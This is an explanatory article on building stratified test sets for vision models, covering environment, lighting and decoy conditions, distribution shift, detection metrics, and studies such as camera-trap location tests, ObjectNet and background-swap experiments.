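# Testing vision models across environments, lighting and decoys with stratified test sets

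## What a stratified test set is

A stratified test set is a set of images for testing a computer vision model, with the number of images from each kind of situation decided in advance. The situations might include forests, night, and scenes containing something that resembles the target. The set's builders label each image with its situation, so they can compute the model's score for each situation separately instead of relying on one score for the whole set. Such sets matter most where a model must work in places or light that its training images did not cover, as in driving, search and rescue, or landmine clearance.

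### One detector in two places

Suppose a search team wants to use a detector, a model that draws a box around each person it finds in an image, to look for a missing hiker in a forest at night. Its developers trained it on photographs of city streets by day. The team first tests it on 1,000 images with one person in each, 950 from the city by day and 50 from the forest at night. The detector finds 90% of the people in the city images and 20% of those in the forest images, which is 855 plus 10 people, or 86.5% overall. This overall figure is correct but nearly useless to the team, because the detector found only 20% of the people in the conditions where the team will use it. The city images outweigh the forest images in the overall figure because, as Zendel (2023) points out in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, whatever is common in the test data affects the result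 more than whatever is rare.

Those numbers are invented, but measured ones follow the same pattern. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 driving images taken on clear days, then tested them in clear weather, fog, rain, snow and at night. YOLO11m, from the widely used YOLO family of fast detectors, did best in clear weather. Its mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1, defined below) was 0.68 in clear weather, 0.69 in fog, 0.52 in both rain and snow, and 0.32 at night. Its average over the four unfamiliar conditions was 0.51, which is close to its scores in rain and snow but far above its score at night.

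The night figure also needs careful interpretation, because the clear images come from one driving dataset and the others from a second, so the streets and cameras change along with the weather. The score also weights four kinds of object equally, though the 487 night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m found five of the trucks. On cars, which are plentiful, its score fell from 0.83 to 0.65, a clear loss but much smaller than the drop in the overall score.

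Better models narrow the gap between day and night scores but don't close it. On another driving benchmark, using the same 0-to-100 score, *GIFT* (2026) reports 56.2 by day, 35.8 on clear nights and 14.2 on rainy nights for an older detector, Faster R-CNN. The best method in the comparison, built on a large pretrained vision model, scores 76.0, 63.3 and 49.9 in the same conditions.

Forests pose their own difficulties for person detectors. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (search and rescue), Manzini and Murphy (2023) took a detector that matched the state of the art on HERIDAL, a set of aerial images from mountain search exercises, and ran it on drone footage from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. It mistook tree limbs and rocks for people and missed members of the search team. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*,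 note that the detector had found 84.0% of the people on the benchmark but gave no useful lead over 18,759 frames from the real search. Part of the difficulty is that dense canopy hides people from a drone overhead, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *ForestPersons*, a dataset of 96,482 images from beneath the trees.

### Training images, test images and distribution shift

A model learns from a training set, which consists of images labelled with the right answers. Developers usually hold back a validation set, which they use to make choices such as how long to train, and a test set, which they use to measure the finished model. Ultralytics' *Splits that Tell the Truth*, a lesson from the company behind recent YOLO models, advises developers to look at the test score only after making every decision, because each choice based on a set of images fits the model a little more closely to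 those images.

The test score stands in for something nobody can measure directly, the model's performance on all the images it will ever meet. For a classifier $f$ and a test set $S$ of images $x$ with correct labels $y$, the test error is the share of wrong answers:

$$L_S(f)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

This share is a fair estimate of future error only if the test images and the future images come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of image, with its label, is as common in one as in the other. That condition is easy to break, even without a deliberate change of environment or lighting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure that had produced the test images of ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image classification, and collected 10,000 new ones. Accuracy fell by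 11 to 14 percentage points across a broad range of models. Chance accounts for about one point at that sample size, and Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

Distribution shift is any difference between the images a model is trained on and those it is tested or used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of such shifts, describes the data as a mixture of domains, such as regions or cameras. Domain $d$ makes up a share $q_d^{\text{train}}$ of the training data and $q_d^{\text{test}}$ of the test data. Three forms of shift matter for stratified testing.

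- **New kinds of image.** Some domain has $q_d^{\text{train}}=0$ and $q_d^{\text{test}}>0$. The city detector in the forest is a case, and so is a wildlife model that goes to work on camera traps outside its training set.
- **Changed class frequencies.** The objects are familiar but turn up in other proportions. In the data that Mahin and colleagues used, people make up about 10% of the labelled objects in the clear training images and 29% of those in the night images.
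- **Changed mix of known subgroups.** Every domain occurs in training, but the shares differ. For *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the researchers built five training sets of 40,000 images with different ratios of day to night and tested on night images alone.

A model can still do badly on a subgroup that was in its training data. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises land use in satellite images. It was trained on images from both the Americas and Africa, but its accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

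Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put these forms into one formula. They split an image into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the object itself, and attributes $a$, such as background or lighting. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

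The last factor is the frequency of the class. The middle factor equals 1 when the attribute is unrelated to the label. If most training photographs of people show pavements, it rises above 1 for pavements, and the pavement itself makes the model more confident that a person is present. Yang and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, and they note that real datasets often mix several kinds of shift. The formula also assumes that the core features look the same in training and test, which is doubtful at night, when a person in a forest may be a slightly darker patch among dark patches.

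A distribution shift does not always reduce a model's performance. Koh and colleagues list several shifts that caused no drop, including one in object recognition for driving across different locations. Measuring whether a particular shift affects a particular model requires sorting the test images by condition.

### Conditions, strata and cells

Suppose the search team builds a test set around three factors: the environment (city, forest or farmland), the lighting (day, dusk or night) and the presence or absence of a decoy. A decoy is something in the image that a model could mistake for the target, such as a tree stump shaped roughly like a crouching person. Each value of a factor, such as "night", is a condition. These conditions give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations.

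| | Day, decoy | Day, no decoy | Dusk, decoy | Dusk, no decoy | Night, decoy | Night, no decoy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Forest | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Farmland | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 900 |

A cell is all the images that share one combination of conditions, such as forest, night and decoy present. A stratum is all the images that share a single condition. The forest stratum is the middle row, 300 images, and the night stratum is the two night columns, also 300. Each image belongs to one cell and three strata. The quota is the number of images the team sets in advance for a cell or stratum. Here it is 50 per cell, but the method doesn't require equal quotas. Each image has tags that record its conditions ("forest", "night", "decoy present"), so a program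 can pick out a cell and score it separately.

Whether an object is a decoy depends on what the model is meant to detect. An abandoned jacket is a decoy for a model that detects people. It would be a target in the forest benchmark of *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026), because bags and clothing on the ground are clues to where a missing person went.

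Researchers also form cells after the data is collected, using whatever information the dataset includes. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), for instance, groups driving images by scene type and time of day. This takes less work than collecting images to a quota, but the cell sizes then depend on how the data happened to be gathered, and the interesting cells may be nearly empty.

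A story about the US Army that probably never happened shows what empty cells can hide. In the usual version, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs held back from training but no better than chance on a new batch. The pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the pictures without tanks on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that disagree on the decade, the army, the kind of photograph and even which pictures were sunny. A version printed in 1992 already calls it a "legend". The story probably grew out of a talk in the early 1960s, at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. It still works as a thought experiment. Tank or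 no tank, crossed with sun or cloud, makes four cells, and the army in the story had photographs for only two of them. A quota for tanks in sunshine would have exposed the fault before the network left the laboratory.

### What the models produce and how to score it

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, and its basic measure is accuracy, the share of images with the right label. A detector produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence, which is the model's score for the strength of that detection. A segmentation model labels every pixel. Zendel distinguishes semantic segmentation, which marks a row of parked cars as one area of "car", from panoptic segmentation, which also separates each car from the next.

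Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual rule uses intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Mahin and colleagues, like many others, require at least 0.50. Two boxes 10 pixels wide and 20 high, offset horizontally by 3 pixels, share 140 pixels out of 260, or 0.54, and count as a match. If the offset is 5 pixels, they share 100 out of 300 and do not match. For small targets, a difference of two pixels can therefore turn a match into a miss. Venkat and Anjali, in whose drone images a person covers only a few pixels, use a looser rule that requires the centre of the detection to lie inside the true box or within 1.5 pixels of it. The same ratio, computed over pixels instead of boxes, is also used to score segmentation.

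Once detections are matched to targets, recall and precision can be calculated. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. If a cell contains 100 people and the detector reports 80 boxes, 60 of them correct, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. The two can differ widely. On cars in clear weather, Mahin and colleagues measured a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.48 for Faster R-CNN, compared with 0.76 and 0.85 for YOLO11m.

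Both shares depend on the confidence threshold, the score above which the detector reports an object. Raising the threshold removes false detections but also some real ones. Average precision avoids the need to choose a single threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold falls from high to low. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of average precision over all classes, and "mAP50" means that a match required an overlap of at least 0.50.

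A person who has to act on the alarms still needs a threshold, and often cares most about false positives per image, the average number of wrong detections in one picture. This measure also works on images with no target. The forest dataset of belongings just mentioned includes 3,423 frames without any object for that purpose, and every box a model draws there is a false alarm. Venkat and Anjali set the thresholds of a small YOLO detector to allow 0.5 or 1.0 false alarms per frame at one location, then kept them fixed. At new locations the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended, which shows that a threshold, like a model, can fail to transfer to a new location.

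### Stratified splits and corruption benchmarks

A stratified test set is easy to confuse with a stratified random split, in which developers divide a pool of images into training and test sets that both keep the pool's proportions, usually those of the classes. If 95% of the pool shows the city by day and 5% shows it at night, a test set of 1,000 images with the same shares contains 50 night images and no forest images, because the pool has none. A stratified test set deliberately departs from the mix of the training data and may require images that nobody has collected yet.

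Random splitting also works poorly for video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and can end up in both the training and validation sets. Ultralytics found that 17 of the 23 validation images in one demonstration dataset had a near-duplicate in the training set. The remedy is to keep all frames from the same recording or camera on one side of the split. When Venkat and Anjali did this for thermal drone images, grouping frames into probable recordings, recall fell from 32.7% to 12.3%. They call the comparison exploratory because they had used frames from the later test groups to help choose one setting.

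Corruption benchmarks add artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and fog to existing test images. Cityscapes-C, which *GIFT* uses, applies 15 types of corruption at 5 levels of severity to street scenes. Because the scene, objects and labels stay the same, any drop in performance comes from the corruption. Koh and colleagues value such benchmarks for allowing controlled experiments, and mention that training with artificial blur has improved results on real blurry photographs. They also cite models that withstand corruptions but still fail when the dataset changes.

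Tests with artificial fog and real fog can give very different results. Faster R-CNN falls from 42.2 to 29.8 in the artificial fog of Cityscapes-C, while Mahin and colleagues measured no loss for Faster R-CNN in real fog. Neither result refutes the other, because the training images differ, the density of the fog surely differs, and the foggy photographs may show easier streets than the clear ones. Real photographs always carry this ambiguity because, as *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) notes, natural weather is entangled with the content of the scene and how it was recorded. Some benchmarks mix real and artificial images, so it is worth checking how each condition's images were made. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) reports that in the driving benchmark with the rainy nights, the clear day and clear night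 images are real photographs and the rainy ones are computer renderings made from photographs.

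## Environment: new places and unfamiliar backgrounds

"Environment" covers two questions. The first is whether a model works in a new place, with its own vegetation, light, camera position and mix of animals or people. Testing this requires images from places absent from the training set. The second is whether the model uses the background to name the object, for example by treating a pavement as evidence for a person. Testing this requires images of the same kind of object in front of different backgrounds, and a model can fail even in places that are well represented in its training set. A drop in accuracy in a new place may not be due to the background, because the camera, viewing angle and light usually change as well.

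### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) is the classic measurement of the first kind. It used pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in one spot in the wild and which are triggered by heat or motion. A camera trap never moves, so its background hardly changes and "a place" has an exact meaning. The pictures are also taken without a photographer, who would tend to choose good light and center the animal in the frame.

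Beery and colleagues drew 20 cameras at random from a collection of 140. All 20 were in the American Southwest, and together they had taken 57,868 images. The researchers kept to one region so that the same kinds of animals would appear throughout and mainly the place would vary. Nine cameras, again chosen at random, supplied 23,275 test images from unseen locations, and a tenth supplied validation images. The other ten supplied both the training images and a second test set from seen locations. Their images from even days were used for training, apart from a small share for validation, and their 15,827 images from odd days formed the second test set.

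Splitting each camera's images by alternate days puts the same seasons in both the training and test sets. Beery and colleagues found that training on images from before a single cut-off date and testing on later ones made the seen-location test harder, because vegetation and animal populations change with the seasons. Alternating days therefore brings a comparison with the unseen cameras closer to measuring the effect of place alone. However, it also makes the seen-location test very easy, because the model has often trained on pictures from the day before.

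They then trained a classifier to name the animal, once on whole images and once on crops that contained little more than the animal. Both versions leave out empty frames. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Input to the classifier | Error at seen locations | Error at unseen locations | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 2.4 |

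The last two columns support different conclusions about whether cropping helps with new places. Beery and colleagues emphasise the ratio and conclude that the gap remains. A biologist who has to correct the mistakes by hand would care more about the difference, which cropping cuts in half. Some loss was bound to remain, because a crop still has background in its corners and the cameras differ in other ways, such as whether they light the night with infrared or a white flash.

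Changed class frequencies probably don't explain the gap, because the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets. Adding more pictures from the same ten training locations helped only a little. When Beery and colleagues went from a quarter of the training images per location to all of them, accuracy on cropped animals at unseen locations rose from 80.6% to 83.4%. They estimate that a classifier needs about 10,000 training examples of an animal to do as well at a new location as it does with 500 at a familiar one. That factor of 20 is rough, because it comes from lines fitted through widely scattered points.

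Finding the animals depended much less on location than naming them did. Faster R-CNN, the older detector from the driving tests above, reached a mean average precision of about 77 at seen locations and 71 at unseen ones. Many of these cameras take a short burst of pictures at each trigger. When Beery and colleagues counted each burst once, using the detector's most confident box, it scored about 85 at both seen and unseen locations. The detector was still far from ready for use, because finding 95% of the animals required a threshold at which only 1% of its boxes were correct.

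Many wildlife systems now use a general detector to find animals anywhere in the world and a regional classifier to name them. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, describes detection as comparatively easy to transfer and classification as harder and specific to a region.

### Detectors that tied animals to scenes

A detector that must both find and name an animal can still fail badly. In *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments*, Singh, Pietrasik and colleagues (2019) wanted to warn bus drivers and airport guards in Alberta about large animals such as moose, bears and deer. Few photographs show these animals in places like runways, so they trained on 572 video sequences from zoos, nature films and YouTube, and compared eight detectors.

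In their main comparison, Singh and colleagues trained detectors on about 1,000 images per species and varied only where those images came from. In one version, they took the training frames from 33 sequences and the test frames from the other 539. In the second, they took a few training frames from every sequence and tested on the rest. They scored each detector at the confidence threshold where its average precision over the species equalled its average recall. The scores were nearly perfect when the training frames came from every sequence, but between 35% and 60% when they came from only 33.

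This comparison exaggerates the effect of the background because taking frames from every sequence, like splitting video at random, puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Beery and colleagues avoid the worst of this by assigning alternate days to training and testing.

Singh and colleagues also scored the detectors without regard to species, so that a box labelled "bear" around a deer counted as correct. On the unseen sequences, this more than doubled the score of YOLOv3, an early member of the YOLO family, because it had found many of the animals but misidentified them. When Singh and colleagues looked through the images, they found that YOLOv3 had linked species to scenes. It labelled a deer as a bear when similar scenes had appeared in the training images of bears but not in those of deer. The other detectors made this mistake less often but missed the animal altogether more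 often. A missed animal matters far more to a bus driver than a wrong species name, so the same fall in score can have very different consequences on the road.

Singh and colleagues addressed this by cutting animals out of existing pictures and pasting them into photographs of airports and highways. Detectors trained on 78 of these composites per species did better than those trained on 1,000 real photographs or 20,000 video frames per species. However, the test images were more composites made with the same 26 backgrounds. The result therefore confirms how much a familiar background helps, but doesn't show how well the detectors would work at a new site.

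### Camera-trap models since then

Later benchmarks also held out whole locations. The iWildCam competitions divided their images by camera, and WILDS, the benchmark of distribution shifts described above, includes a version of iWildCam with 182 animal species. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) notes that none of this version's test locations appear in its training set. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP does poorly on it without further training and much better with it. CLIP is an image-text model from OpenAI that learned to match images with descriptions from 400 million captioned pictures. It can classify an image "zero-shot", picking the best match from a list of class names without having trained on that task.

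Researchers also still use the original 20 cameras, which allows a rough comparison across eight years. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, trained several models on automatic crops of the animals from the seen locations. The best was WildCLIP, a version of CLIP for camera traps, with error rates of 8.3% at seen locations and 15.5% at unseen ones, compared with 8.1% and 19.6% for the cropped animals of 2018. The crops differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the error at a new location is still nearly twice the error at a familiar one. Plain CLIP, which trained on neither group of cameras, got 39.1% right on the first group and 34.7% on the second, so some of that gap seems to arise because the second group's images are somewhat harder in themselves.

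Moving to another continent lowers accuracy far more. Santamaria and colleagues added a small trainable layer to CLIP and trained it on pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania. It classified 84.8% of new Serengeti images correctly, but only 16.2% of the images from the American cameras in the unseen group. That drop is misleading on its own because many of the 16 American classes are not among the 46 African ones, so the model also had to name animals for which it had no training pictures. A fairer baseline is plain CLIP, which scored 34.7% on the same American images. Training on African wildlife lowered that accuracy by more than 18 points. *WildIng*'s own method, which adds written descriptions of each species and each image, reached 40.0% on those cameras.

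Few field biologists would use the models in those experiments as they stand, but Fergus tested models they can download. He trained DeepFaune, an open classifier from a French consortium, further on British animals. On held-out crops from his own archive, the first version had a macro-F1 of 0.99, which is the average across species of a score combining precision and recall. On 20,212 images from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project with its own cameras, that version was correct for 88.8%, and a version built on a newer DeepFaune model was correct for 90.6%.

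The drop from 0.99 to about 0.9 can't be attributed to new places alone, because the task changed too. The archive test used crops that all contained an animal, while the MammalWeb test used whole images, including 2,857 empty ones. The first version reported an animal in 848 of the empty images. It also labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species that is in its training data but not in the MammalWeb test images. A classifier trained on more species can assign more wrong labels at a site where most of those species don't live.

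Fergus's check for overlap is worth copying. Before testing, he compared the MammalWeb images with his archive and found 1,039 exact copies, although the two collections had separate origins. He removed every burst of images that contained a copy. Other pictures from the same contributors might still show familiar places, so he also reported results for the 26 contributors with no copies. The first version scored 90.5% on their images, so familiar sites do not seem to have inflated the main result, but this subset has only 1,850 images, too few to reveal a difference of a point or two.

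The number of places in a test set can matter more than the number of images. On the MammalWeb images, the latest DeepFaune model beat Fergus's first version by 2.6 percentage points when he accepted labels as coarse as DeepFaune's, such as "squirrel". He redrew the test set at random 2,000 times to see how far chance could explain this difference. When he redrew bursts of images, the difference ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 points. When he redrew contributors, which comes closer to drawing new sites, it ranged from −0.2 to 4.6, so the lead might disappear with other contributors. Most of the 20,000 images came from 51 people. The search team's 300 forest images could likewise all come from one forest, and results on them would then be weak evidence about other forests. A quota for an environment needs a minimum number of separate places as well as images.

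An average over places can also hide how unevenly a model performs. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) scored BioCLIP 2 separately at each of 546 cameras. BioCLIP 2 is an image-text model for biology that covers more than 800,000 species, and they gave it the list of species to expect at each camera. Without further training, it exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras and fell between 50% and 80% at another 162. A wildlife manager cannot yet tell in advance which group a camera will fall into, and Jeon and colleagues list this as an open question.

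They also found that conditions at a single site change over time. They divided each camera's images into periods of about a month, trained the model on everything up to a given date and tested it on the next period. For 20 of the cameras, they report an average accuracy of 75.8% without any local training and 53.2% after ordinary training on local images. The drop occurs partly because a month at one camera may yield very few pictures of some species, and partly because the backgrounds and animals change between periods. A training method that corrects for rare species and alters less of the model raised the average to 82.2%. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) calls for tests at unseen sites before anyone relies on a camera-trap model because of results like these, which also suggest testing again at the same site later in the year.

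### ObjectNet: familiar objects in unusual positions

None of the camera-trap studies can show how much of a loss in accuracy comes from the background, because nobody controlled which animals appeared where. Barbu and colleagues did control where objects appeared when they built ObjectNet in 2019. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph household objects at home. A phone app told the workers where and how to place each object and which angle to photograph it from. Ordinary web photographs usually show a hammer from the side on a workbench, but in ObjectNet it might stand on its head on a bed. The test set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

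According to the summary in Borji (2023), *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, the best models of the time scored about 40 to 45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. In an earlier reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji questioned how much of this drop was due to the objects' unusual settings. He pointed out that Barbu and colleagues had given the models whole photographs. A classifier labels the image as a whole, so if a photograph of a hammer on a bed also shows a pillow, the answer "pillow" would be marked wrong.

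Borji drew boxes around the target objects and ran the models on the boxes alone. This raised accuracy by about 20 to 30% in his own experiments. Measured against the published figures, it recovered about 10 to 15% of the lost performance, and he agreed with Barbu and colleagues that the models still did very badly. The follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), adds that ImageNet's pictures are less cluttered than ObjectNet's, so the clutter was also unfamiliar to the models. It also questions the comparison with people, who had recognised about 95% of the objects, because naming whatever objects they saw in the picture is a different task from choosing a single label.

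Cropping removes the other objects as well as most of the room, and leaves the odd rotation and viewpoint unchanged, so it does not isolate the background either. Because ObjectNet changes all of these at once, we cannot tell from its overall score which of them lowered accuracy.

People find ObjectNet's objects no harder to recognise than ImageNet's. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, cropped 4,771 images from the two sets and showed them to viewers for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Viewers needed about the same time to recognise objects from either set. Models therefore seem to struggle with ObjectNet more because of their training data than because its objects are blurred or hidden, though cropping removed the clutter in this study as well.

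A detector should cope better with clutter because it can put a box around each object. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) tested this with boxes for ObjectNet. EfficientDet, a detector trained on the widely used COCO dataset, had an average precision of 70.4 on COCO's test images and 41.6 on ObjectNet, at the usual overlap threshold of 0.50. It scored 52.7 on ordinary photographs from a third dataset, Open Images. More than half of the drop therefore occurs when the images come from a different dataset, even without objects deliberately put in unusual places.

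Since then, the gap on the usual version of ObjectNet has closed for the largest models. The table gives zero-shot accuracy from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces a family of image-text models from Meta and compares them with Google's SigLIP 2.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
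| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| SigLIP 2, medium | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP 2, small | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |

The largest models do better on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the small ones lose five to seven points. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a model in the same size class as the medium SigLIP 2 that loses 1.8 points, scoring 82.3% on ImageNet and 80.5% on ObjectNet. The two columns have different scales, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and this version of ObjectNet has 113. On all of ObjectNet's 313 classes, even the best model gets about one object in five wrong.

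These scores also mean something different from those of 2019. The early models learned from ImageNet's roughly one million photographs. Meta's models learned from 5.4 billion captioned pictures, which probably include many objects in unusual places, such as hammers on beds. ObjectNet may therefore no longer lie far outside the training data, and a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a model will perform in places that rarely appear on the web, such as a runway or a minefield.

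### Swapping the background

To measure the effect of the background alone, a test has to keep the object and change what is behind it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this by cutting out objects and pasting them onto different backgrounds to build a dataset called ImageNet-9.

1. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish. Each has 450 test images.
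2. They cut the object out of each image with a program that traces its outline, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.
3. They made empty backgrounds by taking the object's whole box out of a picture and filling the hole with repeated strips of the surroundings.
4. They pasted each object onto a background from another image of the same class, so that an insect might move from one leaf to another.
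5. They pasted the same objects onto backgrounds from classes chosen at random, so that the insect might end up on water or a road.

The random backgrounds carry no information about the right answer, while the same-class backgrounds still point to the right class. Both sets of pasted images have rough edges and mismatched light, which may lower a model's score, so comparing the random-background images with the original photographs would mix the effect of these flaws with the effect of the background. Subtracting the random-background score from the same-class score removes the effect of the cutting and pasting and leaves the effect of the background's class. Xiao and colleagues call this difference the background gap.

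Their results for ResNet-50, a standard classifier, show why the extra version is necessary. They tested one copy trained on all of ImageNet and another trained only on images of the nine broad classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
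| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Both copies lost about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds. Results on the same-class backgrounds show that the first copy lost only six of those points to misleading backgrounds, and the rest to the cutting and pasting or to having a different background of the right kind. The second copy lost 14 points to misleading backgrounds. It could also name the class of 43.6% of the images from which the object was missing, when guessing would give 11.1%. A little of this ability may come from the size of the filled-in hole, which hints at the size of the object. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain why training on all of ImageNet helps so much, but neither finer classes nor more images made much difference, and they left the question open.

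The most quoted figure from this study, that backgrounds can fool a model on 87.5% of images, describes a worst case. For each object, Xiao and colleagues searched for a background that would make the model predict the background's class, and they found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. A search team whose drone flies over ordinary woodland should expect an effect closer to the background gap, unless that woodland contains many of the worst backgrounds.

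More accurate models tended to have a smaller gap, although they were also better at guessing the class from the background alone. They had learned to use both object and background, and to give more weight to the object when the two disagreed. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds reduced the dependence on background much further and raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on the original photographs. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. People rely on context too, particularly when an object is blurred, and the background is legitimate evidence for a camera that will watch one runway for years, but relying on it is dangerous in a drone that goes to a different valley on every mission.

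### Background cues in image-text models

Image-text models learn from captions, but a model shown a captioned camel can also learn about the desert behind it. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports an early check on Waterbirds, an artificial set of birds pasted onto land or water, in which CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water but 70.1% over land. CLIP still seems less dependent on such cues than simpler classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) collected images likely to mislead a model, including 50 known quirks of ImageNet, and found that CLIP separated them from true members of the class better than linear classifiers did. Larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones, but CLIP did worse with ambiguous words such as "crane" and with writing in the picture.

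Pasted birds look artificial, so Wang and colleagues built a test from natural photographs in 2024. *SwordBench* (2026) describes their dataset, CounterAnimal, as containing pictures of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, divided into a common group, such as polar bears on snow, and an uncommon group, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do reasonably well on the common group and significantly worse on the uncommon one.

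How much of that drop comes from the background is disputed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that the two groups were chosen using CLIP's own accuracy, so CLIP is bound to score lower on the second group, whatever made those images hard. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that the gaps cannot come from background cues alone. The effect of the background is hard to isolate in natural photographs. A bear on grass may also be dirtier, half hidden or further from the camera than a bear on snow, and photographers cannot capture the same bear in the same pose on both.

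*Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a dataset that varies the background and other visual features in controlled steps, and uses it to compare 18 versions of CLIP. The method is similar to that of ImageNet-9. It has the same main advantage, that the difference between two images is known, and presumably some of the same risk that models react to signs of editing.

Another approach uses CounterAnimal's natural photographs but controls which ones the model trains on. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) takes pairs of animals that look alike, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and trains a classifier on pictures that show each species against only one kind of background. The test set contains some pictures with the same pairing and many with the backgrounds exchanged. Two species and two backgrounds make four cells, of which the training set covers two and the test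 set covers all four. A classifier that has learned only the background will get the pictures with the training pairing right and nearly all of the exchanged ones wrong.

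## Lighting and time of day

Before the search team can collect its 300 night images, it has to decide which images count as night. The team could define night by clock time, the height of the sun, the amount of light on the scene or how dark the picture looks. A forest at 2 a.m. in winter meets all four definitions, but many other scenes meet only some of them.

### Four meanings of "night"

Clock time is the easiest measure of lighting to record, because most cameras store it with the picture. But the light at a given hour changes with the season, so 9 p.m. is dark in December and may be light in June. The height of the sun accounts for the season and can be calculated from the date, time and place of a photograph. A common convention counts the evening as dark once the sun is more than 6 degrees below the horizon. However, lighting also depends on clouds, trees and street lamps, which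 the sun's height does not measure.

A light meter does account for them, because it measures illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, in lux. *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025), a laboratory study described below, treats 1,000 lux as roughly an overcast day and 10 lux as twilight. The fourth definition uses only the image: a program averages the brightness of the pixels and labels the image dark if the average is below a set value. This works even on old photographs with no record of the time or the light.

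Suppose "night" means the time is between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., or the sun is more than 6 degrees below the horizon, or the target receives less than 50 lux, or the average pixel value is in the darkest quarter of the scale. The light levels in the table are invented but plausible.

| Scene | Night by the clock? | By the sun? | By the light on the target? | By the look of the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
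| Floodlit street at midnight, 200 lux | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if black sky fills most of the frame |
| Road tunnel at noon, 30 lux | No | No | Yes | Usually not, because the camera brightens it |
| Forest at 8 p.m., sun 3 degrees below the horizon, 5 lux under the trees | No | No | Yes | Usually not, but with noise or blur |
| Town in the far north at midnight in June | Yes | No | No | No |

The same model can get a different night score depending on how the team defines night. If the team goes by the clock, its night images could be mostly floodlit streets, and a detector might do well on them but still fail in the forest. The definition also affects comparisons between cells. After dark, lamps usually light people in the city but not people in the forest, so the two night cells differ in light as well as environment. The team could see this difference by recording a lux reading for each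 image, although a single reading describes only one spot, and a street at night alternates between lamplight and deep shadow.

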